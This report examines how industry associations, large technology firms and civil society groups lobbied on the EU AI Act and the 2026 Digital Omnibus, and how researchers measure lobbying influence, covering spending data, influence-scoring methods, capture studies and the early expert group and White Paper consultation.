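# How industry associations shaped the content of European AI safety obligations

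## The AI Act's safety duties and the groups that lobby on them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it also binds American developers. The EU chose binding rules, while most governments elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha recalls in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing some of the Act's duties and rewriting others.

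Many of those duties are short and general. A company that sells a high-risk system has to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The practical meaning of both words depends on technical standards, codes and guidelines that other people write later. Trade associations, which represent companies collectively to lawmakers, have worked on the text and its follow-up documents since the first consultations in 2018, as have individual companies and consumer, labour and digital rights groups. How much businesses shaped the final wording is disputed.

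### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by their intended use. Article 5 bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a long list of duties. Some other systems carry only transparency duties; for example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. Most other software faces almost no duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the design to EU product safety law, which also governs toys and lifts. In that tradition, the legislator sets broad requirements, the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, and standards bodies supply the engineering detail.

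A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product (or the product itself) where the product already needs a check by an outside body. Or its intended use may fall in one of eight areas that Annex III of the Act lists, among them recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and the courts. The requirements stand in Articles 8 to 15 of the law, which the Council of the European Union issued as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must:

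- run a risk management process over the system's whole life;
- control the quality of training and test data and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give the businesses that use the system adequate instructions;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Further articles add a quality management system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

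Two features of this scheme attract lobbying because they determine how much outside scrutiny a provider faces. The first is internal control, under which providers of most Annex III systems check their own products against the requirements without an outside assessor. The second is the high-risk exemption in Article 6(3), which applies before that check. It allows a provider to conclude that its system, though in a listed area, poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the requirements, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document that judgment and register the system in a public EU database.

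None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Lawmakers added these rules late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The rules have two tiers. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model falls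 in the upper tier. That tier covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises compliance.

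### Who holds the pen

The wording of a duty, or its practical meaning, can change at seven points.

| Stage | Who writes | What outsiders can see and do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Commission officials | Anyone can answer public consultations; the drafting is internal |
| Parliament's amendments | Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), led by one or more rapporteurs | Amendments and votes are public; MEPs choose whom they meet |
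| Council's amendments | Officials of the national governments, under a rotating presidency | Working meetings are closed; lobbyists go through national ministries |
| Trilogue | Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission | Closed; drafts mostly reach outsiders through leaks |
| Harmonised standards | Committees of the European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Experts enter through national standards bodies; working drafts stay inside |
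| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the AI Office appoints | Model providers and other participants comment on successive drafts |
| Later changes | The three institutions for amendments; the Commission alone for delegated acts and guidelines | Consultations, then the same mix of open and closed steps |

The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, illustrates the legislative part of the process. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the later dates. MEPs adopted their amendments on 26 March 2026, and by 13 May a Council representative had promised in writing to accept a common text. The Parliament voted for that text, which replaced its March amendments, on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June. Researchers can compare the March amendments with the June law line by line,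 but the official papers do not show which negotiator gave up which line, or at whose request. The record of the original Act has the same gap.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following them gives companies a legal advantage called the presumption of conformity. The rule, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), applies once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system or model that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance some other way, but it must then do that work itself and accept the legal uncertainty. Where product law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment, the amended Article 43 allows this for high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering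 all the Act's requirements for such systems. The Commission can adopt common specifications itself when suitable standards are missing. A committee of engineers therefore settles much of what "appropriate" accuracy means, subject to the Commission's decision to cite the resulting standard. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry involvement in writing standards, together with the discretion that providers have, could weaken the limits on AI agents.

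The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has less legal force. A provider can rely on it to show compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, but recital 41 of the Omnibus says codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through an implementing act.

Much is still undecided. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit the high-risk duties wherever existing product law already gives equal protection. The Parliament and the Council can block such an act within three months but cannot amend it. The Commission must also issue guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can integrate the Act's risk and quality procedures into the ones they already run. Associations with technical staff can follow this work, which gets far less press coverage than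 a parliamentary vote.

### Whom the groups represent

"Industry" covers companies that want different things from the Act, and several associations have members on both sides of a dispute.

The associations closest to the large American technology companies include CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO, lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta among CCIA Europe's members. DOT Europe represents online platforms, and ITI is a Washington-based association with an office in Brussels. DigitalEurope has a broader membership, which includes many of the same American companies, as Kroet (2025) notes in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, as well as European industrial firms and national associations such as Germany's Bitkom. BusinessEurope, the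 confederation of national employers' federations, lobbies on AI and many other issues. The companies also lobby in their own names, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral have recently opened offices in Brussels.

European manufacturers have their own associations, such as Orgalim for engineering and MedTech Europe for medical devices. Their members sell machines and instruments that were subject to safety rules long before the Act existed, and they mainly fear having to produce a second set of files and assessments for the same product. The Omnibus moved machines out of the direct reach of the Act's high-risk requirements and into the machinery regulation, under which the Commission must write matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. This change matters far more to makers of industrial robots than to search companies.

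Who speaks for small software firms is disputed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents small technology companies. Allied for Startups and ACT | The App Association also say they represent small firms, but SOMO reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft help fund Allied for Startups and that Apple is ACT's main funder. Allied for Startups told SOMO that its sponsors do not influence its positions and that start-ups depend on American capital anyway. ACT called any suggestion that sponsors have authority over its positions "false and misleading". It is not possible to tell from funding alone who is right, because a start-up may sincerely want the same light rules as its sponsor.

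Rights holders (authors' societies, record companies, publishers) are also businesses, but they mostly want more regulation of general-purpose models. They are interested in the copyright policy and the summary of training content, which help them find out whether a developer has used their works. Testing and certification companies earn fees from outside assessments, so they have no reason to favour internal control.

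The groups on the other side also have separate priorities. BEUC, which represents consumers, focuses on redress for buyers, the European Trade Union Confederation on surveillance at work, and digital rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now on police use of face recognition. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence in general. These two also compile most of the lobbying statistics in this field, so much of the data comes from groups that take a side in the debate.

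The sharpest conflict within industry is between firms that build models and firms that build on them. A ten-person company might sell a tool that ranks job applicants using another firm's language model. Recruitment is an Annex III area, so the small company is the provider of a high-risk system and must document the system's accuracy, robustness and handling of bias. But it did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data. The more the law requires of the model's developer, the more documentation the small company receives with the model and the less it has to establish alone. Developers reply that they cannot foresee thousands of uses and that whoever chooses a risky use should be responsible for it. Both arguments have some force, because one firm knows the model and another controls how it is used.

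The amended Article 25 sets out in detail how companies divide the burden. When a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not convert its system to high-risk use, which any supplier can do in its terms. Under a separate paragraph, suppliers whose AI models or other components end up inside a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches of either paragraph can now bring fines. An association with members on both sides of these duties has to find a position that neither side will veto, or take no position. For the start-up groups, sponsors' and members'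 commercial interests are also most likely to conflict over these duties, so this is where the groups' funding matters most.

### Money and meetings

Lobbying organisations declare their budgets in the EU Transparency Register, a public database that the Commission, the Parliament and the Council run together. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have used its entries to calculate how much the digital industry spends each year on lobbying the EU. *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025) reports that this spending rose by more than half in four years, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The latest total covers 733 companies and associations, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Kroet reports that the ten biggest spenders account for €49 million of it, up from €40 million two years before. DigitalEurope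 is one of the ten, and its budget had grown by €1.2 million.

*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, uses register data from 11 May 2026 and counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million in lobbying spending. The 23 technology lobbyists it counts declare €73 million between them, 57.8% more than in 2020 and more than the largest lobbyists in finance, energy or chemicals. Meta declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Among the general business groups, BusinessEurope declares at least €6 million and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU €1.5 million. The €73 million cannot be used to extend the earlier series because it leaves out the hundreds of smaller spenders.

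Meetings are a second measure of lobbying. The Financial Times matched the register against the meeting records of the Parliament and the Commission since the June 2024 election. According to Andersen (2026), *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, it found 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, more than for any single European company. Businesses and their associations took part in over 63% of all meetings with registered groups. The newspaper calls its figures estimates because the records had errors and gaps, and it checked part of the results by hand. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* counted only MEPs' meetings from July 2024, and found 458 for Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together, against 101 for the American Chamber of Commerce. The largest companies seem to do much of their lobbying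 themselves, at least in the Parliament, which makes it harder to credit an association with a change that its biggest members also sought.

Only part of this effort concerns AI, as the same lobbyists also work on platform rules, competition, privacy and cloud services. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* reports that AI came up in 58 of 146 meetings (about 40%) between the big technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025. The figures do not separate the AI Act from other AI business, such as public investment.

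The register has larger flaws. It is not legally binding, and lobbyists declare their own spending. After Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about suspect entries in 2025, the register's staff obtained corrections worth €47.7 million. LobbyControl emphasises under-reporting, and nine corporate lobbies had declared too little, but upward corrections came to only €2.45 million. The rest were reductions and deleted entries, and the big errors in that batch overstated spending. Corporate lobbying spending can't be compared directly with that of non-commercial groups, because since September 2021 organisations that register as non-commercial have declared only their total budget, not how much of it goes to lobbying.

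Growth in lobbying is also hard to measure. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* counts 4,112 new registrations in 2025, compared with hundreds in earlier years, and attributes the increase largely to new rules that make registration a condition for some kinds of access. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from groups that were already lobbying but had not registered. Meeting counts are hard to compare over time too, because since December 2024 the Commission has required all its managers to report meetings with lobbyists, whereas previously only commissioners, their close advisers and directors-general did so (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access*).

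MEPs may still meet lobbyists who are not in the register, and Andersen puts the number of such meetings at about 29,000. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that 88 members had declared no meetings, and that "exchange of views" was among the most common subjects the other members listed. Lobbying in national capitals is largely not visible from Brussels, though it is the natural way to reach the Council. Bitkom, for example, declared about €4.98 million for 2024 in Germany's lobby register, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Budget entries also do not record what a group asked for on a given article of a law, or whether it got it.

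For that reason the totals measure effort. A company may spend more because it is winning, or because a law it failed to stop is about to take effect. LobbyControl reads the rising budgets as a sign that lobbying works. Companies presumably do expect something for their money, but the budgets could also have risen when they did because companies were reacting to more regulation. In the Financial Times count, the environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings, well ahead of Google, yet over the same two years environmental groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy.

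## How researchers measure lobbying influence

Campaigners, journalists and many academics measure a group's lobbying influence by comparing its position paper with the finished law and looking for matching passages. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) sets a stricter test, defining influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. By that definition, an association influenced a clause only if the clause would have read differently without its lobbying.

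A law can match a lobby group's position paper even if the group did not influence it. An MEP who already distrusts paperwork may propose cutting it without reading any lobbying letters. Several groups may also have asked for the same thing. If a dozen associations and two governments all want a narrower list of high-risk uses, and the list shrinks, the law matches all their papers and the text doesn't show which of them had influence. A group may also ask only for what it expects to get. An association that would prefer no law at all may request a longer transition period because that seems attainable. If the law includes one, the association's paper will match it well even though the association lost on the point it cared about most.

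The absence of a match can also mislead. A group that seems to have lost may have talked lawmakers out of something worse, which Dür discusses as counteractive lobbying. Officials may also give way before anyone lobbies them. In Dür's example, the Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to a farm reform, so the lobbies need to do little. Some groups also campaign for lost causes because it pleases their members.

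### Scoring what a group obtained

Preference attainment is the closeness of an outcome to what a group asked for, whatever brought it about. The simplest score puts the starting text, the demand and the final text on one numerical scale:

attainment = (final text − starting text) ÷ (demand − starting text)

A score of 0 means that the text did not move, and 1 means that the group got everything it asked for. A negative score means that the text moved away from the group's demand.

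In a hypothetical case, a draft law requires AI providers to keep logs for 24 months. Associations A and B both ask for 12 months, and the final law requires 18. Each association scores (18 − 24) ÷ (12 − 24) = 0.5. But A had sent the rapporteur an estimate of storage costs, which persuaded him to propose 18 months instead of keeping 24. B had sent its demand to a mailbox that nobody read. Without A's letter, the law would still require 24 months, but B's letter made no difference. The two scores are equal because the formula doesn't account for what the law would have required without each association's lobbying.

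Now add a consumer group that wanted to keep the 24 months. The formula cannot score it at all, since its demand equals the starting text and the divisor is zero. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, subtract distances instead:

success = |ideal point − reversion point| − |ideal point − outcome|

A group's ideal point is the result it would like best, and the reversion point is the rule that would apply if the negotiations failed. In the invented case, failure would leave no logging duty, or 0 months. The consumer group therefore gains |24 − 0| − |24 − 18| = 18 months, although it lost six months compared with the draft. A and B gain |12 − 0| − |12 − 18| = 6 months each. If the two associations wanted no duty and asked for 12 months only because that looked achievable, their ideal point is 0 and they each lost 18 months. Whether a group counts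 as a winner can depend on which baseline the researcher picks and whether the group asked for what it actually wanted.

To get these numbers for real laws, Dür and colleagues held 95 interviews with Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010. The officials placed each group, the EU institutions, the reversion point and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. On noise limits for car tyres, the manufacturers opposed any tightening, so their position and the reversion point were both at 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all tyres and were at 100. The law set limits between 70 and 74 decibels depending on tyre width, which the official judged to be three quarters of the way to the environmental groups' position. The manufacturers therefore score −75 and the environmental groups +75.

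The researchers checked 251 of the officials' placements against the groups' own consultation papers and found close agreement. The outcomes still depend on one official's judgements, such as how far 74 decibels lies from 71. Dür and colleagues call their measure "success" rather than influence because they cannot rule out luck.

### Comparing texts by computer

Interviews on this scale take years, so other researchers use software to compare the documents. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver, 2009) proposed identifying winners and losers by comparing groups' written positions with the final policy. *Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver, 2013) applied text analysis to 56 policy issues and 2,696 groups. The program it used, Wordfish, estimates each document's position from how often single words occur in it (Voltolini, 2013, *Book Review*).

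Researchers can use word counts on thousands of documents, but the method suits broad arguments for or against regulation better than disputes over one clause, where replacing "shall" with "should" can turn a duty into advice. Voltolini also objects that the method covers only groups that answered online consultations and does not examine what happens during the negotiation itself. The political scientists Bunea and Ibenskas raised further doubts about this kind of text analysis, and Klüver (2015) replied that none of them prevents researchers from using it successfully.

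Newer language models can compare texts by meaning instead of by word counts. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) matched position papers from 2,558 associations, unions and non-governmental organisations with the speeches and amendments of MEPs who sat from 2014 to 2019. They then checked the matches against retweets and declared meetings. Their best methods ranked an MEP and a lobby group linked by a retweet or meeting above an unlinked pair about three times in four.

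Comparing texts can make opposing positions look alike. In one of the researchers' examples, a speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, came out as highly similar to a paper opposing it, because both covered the same subject in similar vocabulary. The researchers added a test for contradictions to catch such cases. They write that even a correct match means only that the MEP and the lobby probably hold similar views. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers. This is a serious gap for AI, because the largest technology companies do much of their lobbying themselves.

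### Documents from inside, and the people who were there

Researchers can use freedom-of-information requests to obtain unpublished letters, briefing papers and minutes, which help to establish who put which argument to which official, and when. In *Shifting battlegrounds*, Ocelík, Kolk and Irion (2026) used such a request to obtain all the lobby documents submitted in two consultations on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They analysed the documents with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together.

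In the first phase, the companies tried to influence what the law would include and exclude, while in the second they engaged with the more specific interests of other stakeholders. A researcher who read only the later papers would miss the dispute over the law's scope, which may have been the more valuable one. The analysis covers what companies told officials, which does not show whether their arguments succeeded.

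Process tracing reconstructs how a decision was made. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whom it reached, how those people responded and how much of its demand made it into the decision, while testing other explanations at each step. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the part that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a body of company leaders, played in the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles's evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

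Process tracing is the most direct way to test whether lobbying caused an outcome, but it needs evidence for every step in between. If the lobbying took place behind closed doors, a researcher may find nothing and wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Researchers also disagree about what counts as influence. Dür recounts a case in which an oil companies' forum prevented a European compensation fund for pollution damage, yet the original case study describes the forum as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted. His view suits the AI Act better, because much of what the Act's duties require depends on technical questions. Process tracing is also slow, so researchers use it for few cases, often the most controversial ones.

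Interviews cover lobbying that documents miss, such as phone calls and corridor conversations. But lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials tend to insist that nobody influenced them. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of these organisations. Outside experts may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Dür recommends combining methods so that one method's weaknesses do not determine the result.

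### When business wins and loses in Brussels

Across those 70 proposals, Dür and colleagues found that business did worse than citizen groups, their term for groups whose cause is not tied to their members' occupations, such as environmental and consumer organisations. On the subtraction formula, business averaged −1.8 and citizen groups +25.2. About 39% of business groups and companies gained more than five points, against 65% of citizen groups. Their explanation is that the Commission mostly proposes new regulation and most of its proposals become law. Citizen groups usually want the change, while business defends the status quo and at best limits its losses.

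In the same data, business was closer than citizen groups to the final law on the typical issue, where the outcome stood at 50, business at 27 and citizen groups at 100. A campaigner who compares position papers with the final text can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a political scientist who measures the change from the old rules.

Business averaged +9.6 on issues with little conflict between groups and −8.7 on issues with much. It averaged +23.6 where the Parliament had only a limited role, mostly a right to be consulted, and −2.6 under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament has an equal say with the Council. The AI Act passed under the ordinary procedure. Its technical standards and the Code of Practice do not need a parliamentary vote, which suggests that business gains are more likely there than in the Act itself. This is an extrapolation, since Dür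 and colleagues studied only legislative proposals. In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, the same three researchers, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, later tested objections to their finding in case studies of chemicals, financial rules and trade talks. They rejected the idea that business keeps unwelcome proposals off the agenda, but accepted that a focus on legislation overlooks its success in non-legislative decisions.

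Klüver, by contrast, found no general disadvantage for business. She argues that EU institutions trade influence for information, citizen support and economic power, and that influence depends on how much of these a whole coalition can offer. Dür and colleagues found that having more allies did not make a group more successful. The two findings may be compatible, because Dür and colleagues counted allies, whereas Klüver considered what they contributed. Additional allies may add little if they repeat the same arguments.

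Public attention seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. In *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, Rossi argues that corporations were shaping the privacy law until Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance, after which their power fell and privacy advocates got their preferences into the text. Dür and colleagues found no link between press coverage and lobbying success. But they chose almost all their proposals from those already covered in newspapers, so their finding is weak evidence about laws that hardly anyone noticed.

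Some interests may get what they want without lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. Business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage on pandemic policy. The paper interprets this as a form of structural power, in which governments automatically favour some economically important interests. The leaders were rating their own success, and the survey took place in unusual circumstances. Still, the possibility complicates any study of AI rules. A government that wants a national AI company to succeed may defend its interests in the Council unprompted, and the company's position paper will match the outcome as closely as if the company had persuaded the government.

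These findings have two limits when applied to AI. First, most of the measurements start after the Commission has published its proposal, but Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall write that lobbying is most effective while policy is still being formulated. Early evidence, such as the consultation answers that Tallberg and colleagues studied, is therefore especially useful for the AI Act. Second, the large data set covers a period when business mostly resisted the Commission's proposals. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed to delay and loosen existing duties, and groups that later compared lobby papers with the text found that business supported change. If Dür and colleagues are right that the advantage lies with whoever wants to move in the Commission's direction, business had that advantage in the Omnibus.

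### Studies of capture in AI policy

Regulatory capture is a lasting state in which rules or regulators serve the industry at the public's expense, so claiming capture goes further than claiming that industry influenced a clause. Two studies often come up in discussions of AI and capture, but neither measures how far industry has captured the EU's rules.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Asked how industry exerts influence, they mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture (influence over research and researchers) in 10, and information management in 9. These counts suggest which channels to study but don't establish how strong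 each one is. The findings also may not apply to the EU, where institutions and campaign finance differ from those in the US. Comparing drafts of legislation cannot detect agenda-setting, the channel mentioned most often, because an idea that never reached a draft leaves nothing to compare.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials moving to companies), market influence, evasion of law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The paper reports 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

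The researchers drew 25 articles at random from a pool of 100 that they and other experts had deliberately limited to regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for articles on AI policy in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom around three periods, which together covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the AI Act trilogues. From the 24,629 results, they kept only articles from Reuters, which they chose for its reliability. They filtered the titles by keyword and by hand until 181 articles were left, and sampled 75 of those.

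The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' pool but only 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Two people labelled each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. In one disagreement, one reader labelled an article about a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government. The other did not, and they dropped the label.

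The list is also broad enough to include ordinary lobbying, exaggerated claims about technology and public complaints about unfair rules, none of which necessarily changes a law. Many of the instances concern alleged breaches of antitrust, privacy, copyright or labour law, which have little to do with how the AI Act was written. Birhane and colleagues state that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that the results do not establish causal effects on regulation. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The count of 249 cannot support that conclusion, because it measures how often the researchers recognised a mechanism in selected news reports, though the list is useful for deciding what to investigate.

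A related worry is that companies win by supplying most of the evidence regulators see. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this on 2,664 public comments in 40 US federal AI proceedings. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture regulators by supplying information. Companies may supply their evidence in private meetings, which the study does not cover. Tran and colleagues also describe work by Love on 854 US federal rules. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text, so a citation is weak evidence that a comment had an effect.

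### A scale of evidence

Evidence of lobbying influence on the AI Act ranges in strength from a sentence in a position paper to an official's account of why a clause changed. The table below sorts this evidence into four levels. To meet one level, the evidence must also meet all the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the record contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated demand | A dated paper or consultation answer asks for a specific change | Whether the group got it, and whether it really wanted more |
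| 2. Matching text | A later draft or the final text makes that change | Whether lawmakers already agreed or followed someone else |
| 3. Documented contact | A letter, e-mail or meeting record places the demand before someone who could change the text, in time to matter | Whether that person acted on it |
| 4. Traced causal step | Internal notes, successive drafts or accounts from more than one side connect the contact to the change, and other explanations fit less well | How much the group contributed compared with others who pushed the same way |

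Level 3 evidence does not prove influence. If Association B's unread e-mail had been sent to the rapporteur, and a journalist later obtained the contents of the mailbox, there would be a demand, a match and a record of contact, even though B had no effect on the law. A match is stronger evidence when the wording is distinctive, because two people rarely choose the same unusual phrase by chance. But researchers need to check which text came first, because lobbyists also copy from leaked drafts.

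For changes made in trilogue, level 4 will usually depend on leaks or participants' memories. These sources tend to cover the best-known disputes, so a lack of evidence about an obscure annex is a poor reason to think that nobody influenced it. If a group's demand is missing from the final law, that is good evidence that the group did not get what it asked for, but the group may still have stopped something it feared more.

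## 2018 to April 2021: advice, consultation and the Commission's first draft

The Commission worked on AI policy for three years before it published a legal text. It took advice from an expert group, set out its options in a policy paper and asked the public to comment. Some choices from these years remained in the final Act, including internal control, the procedure under which providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance.

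### The expert group

In its 2018 call for members, the European Commission planned a High-Level Expert Group on AI with up to 30 members, who would give non-binding advice. That June it appointed 52 people, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reports 500 applicants and lists Google, IBM, BMW, Bosch and SAP among the companies with a seat.

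Nearly half the members came from business. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 26 out of 56, alongside 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) gives figures for the final membership of 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Both counts put the business share at 46%, and the totals probably differ because the Commission replaced members who left. Breton, the internal market commissioner, explained that the group needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. But according to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission had first planned for fewer companies and more civil society experts. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when a subsidiary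 union gave one up.

At least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both told EUobserver that their funders did not influence their work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that money can matter even if it changes nobody's mind, because academics critical of the companies are less likely to apply for such posts. Floridi's later work is a small piece of evidence against a simple link between funding and opinion. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), which Floridi wrote with three co-authors, called for stronger safeguards around the internal checks in the Commission's draft, although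 Google and Microsoft had told the Commission that they could assess themselves.

The most specific account of industry pressure inside the group concerns "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would ban. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who led the work on them, told EUobserver that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger also said that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. The group dropped the red lines and described "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but the group's published text is consistent with it. The industry's success did not last, as the Commission proposed in April 2021 to ban several practices, including social scoring by public authorities. Google's representative also lost a smaller argument when other members refused to copy a passage from the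 company's ethics guidelines into the group's recommendations.

The group's influence on the draft is easier to show than that of its business members. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the group recommended risk-based governance in June 2019. The Commission built the law on that idea, but few people on any side opposed it, so its adoption is weak evidence of who had influence. The group also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the Commission used five of them. EUobserver found the reason for the omissions in a footnote, where the Commission called environmental and social well-being "too vague for a legal act".

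### The White Paper and what the groups wanted

The European Commission published its White Paper, a document setting out policy options, on 19 February 2020, with an online survey. The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, which would be assessed before going on sale. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. Other AI could carry a voluntary label. The consultation closed on 14 June with over 1,250 replies, including separate position papers, according to AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020).

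The survey answers are the best systematic record of what organisations wanted before the draft. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses 505 of the 1,216 responses, excluding 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505, and about a quarter of these 201 respondents worked in technology.

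Respondents had rated six concerns about AI from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"): that it may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to obtain, or be inaccurate. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a score for concern. They built a score for regulatory stringency in the same way, from respondents' ratings of the importance of mandatory requirements on six subjects: training data, record-keeping, information about the system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. They then used a regression to estimate the average score for each type of group.

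| Type of group | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (such as trade unions and public authorities) | 4.57 | 4.76 |

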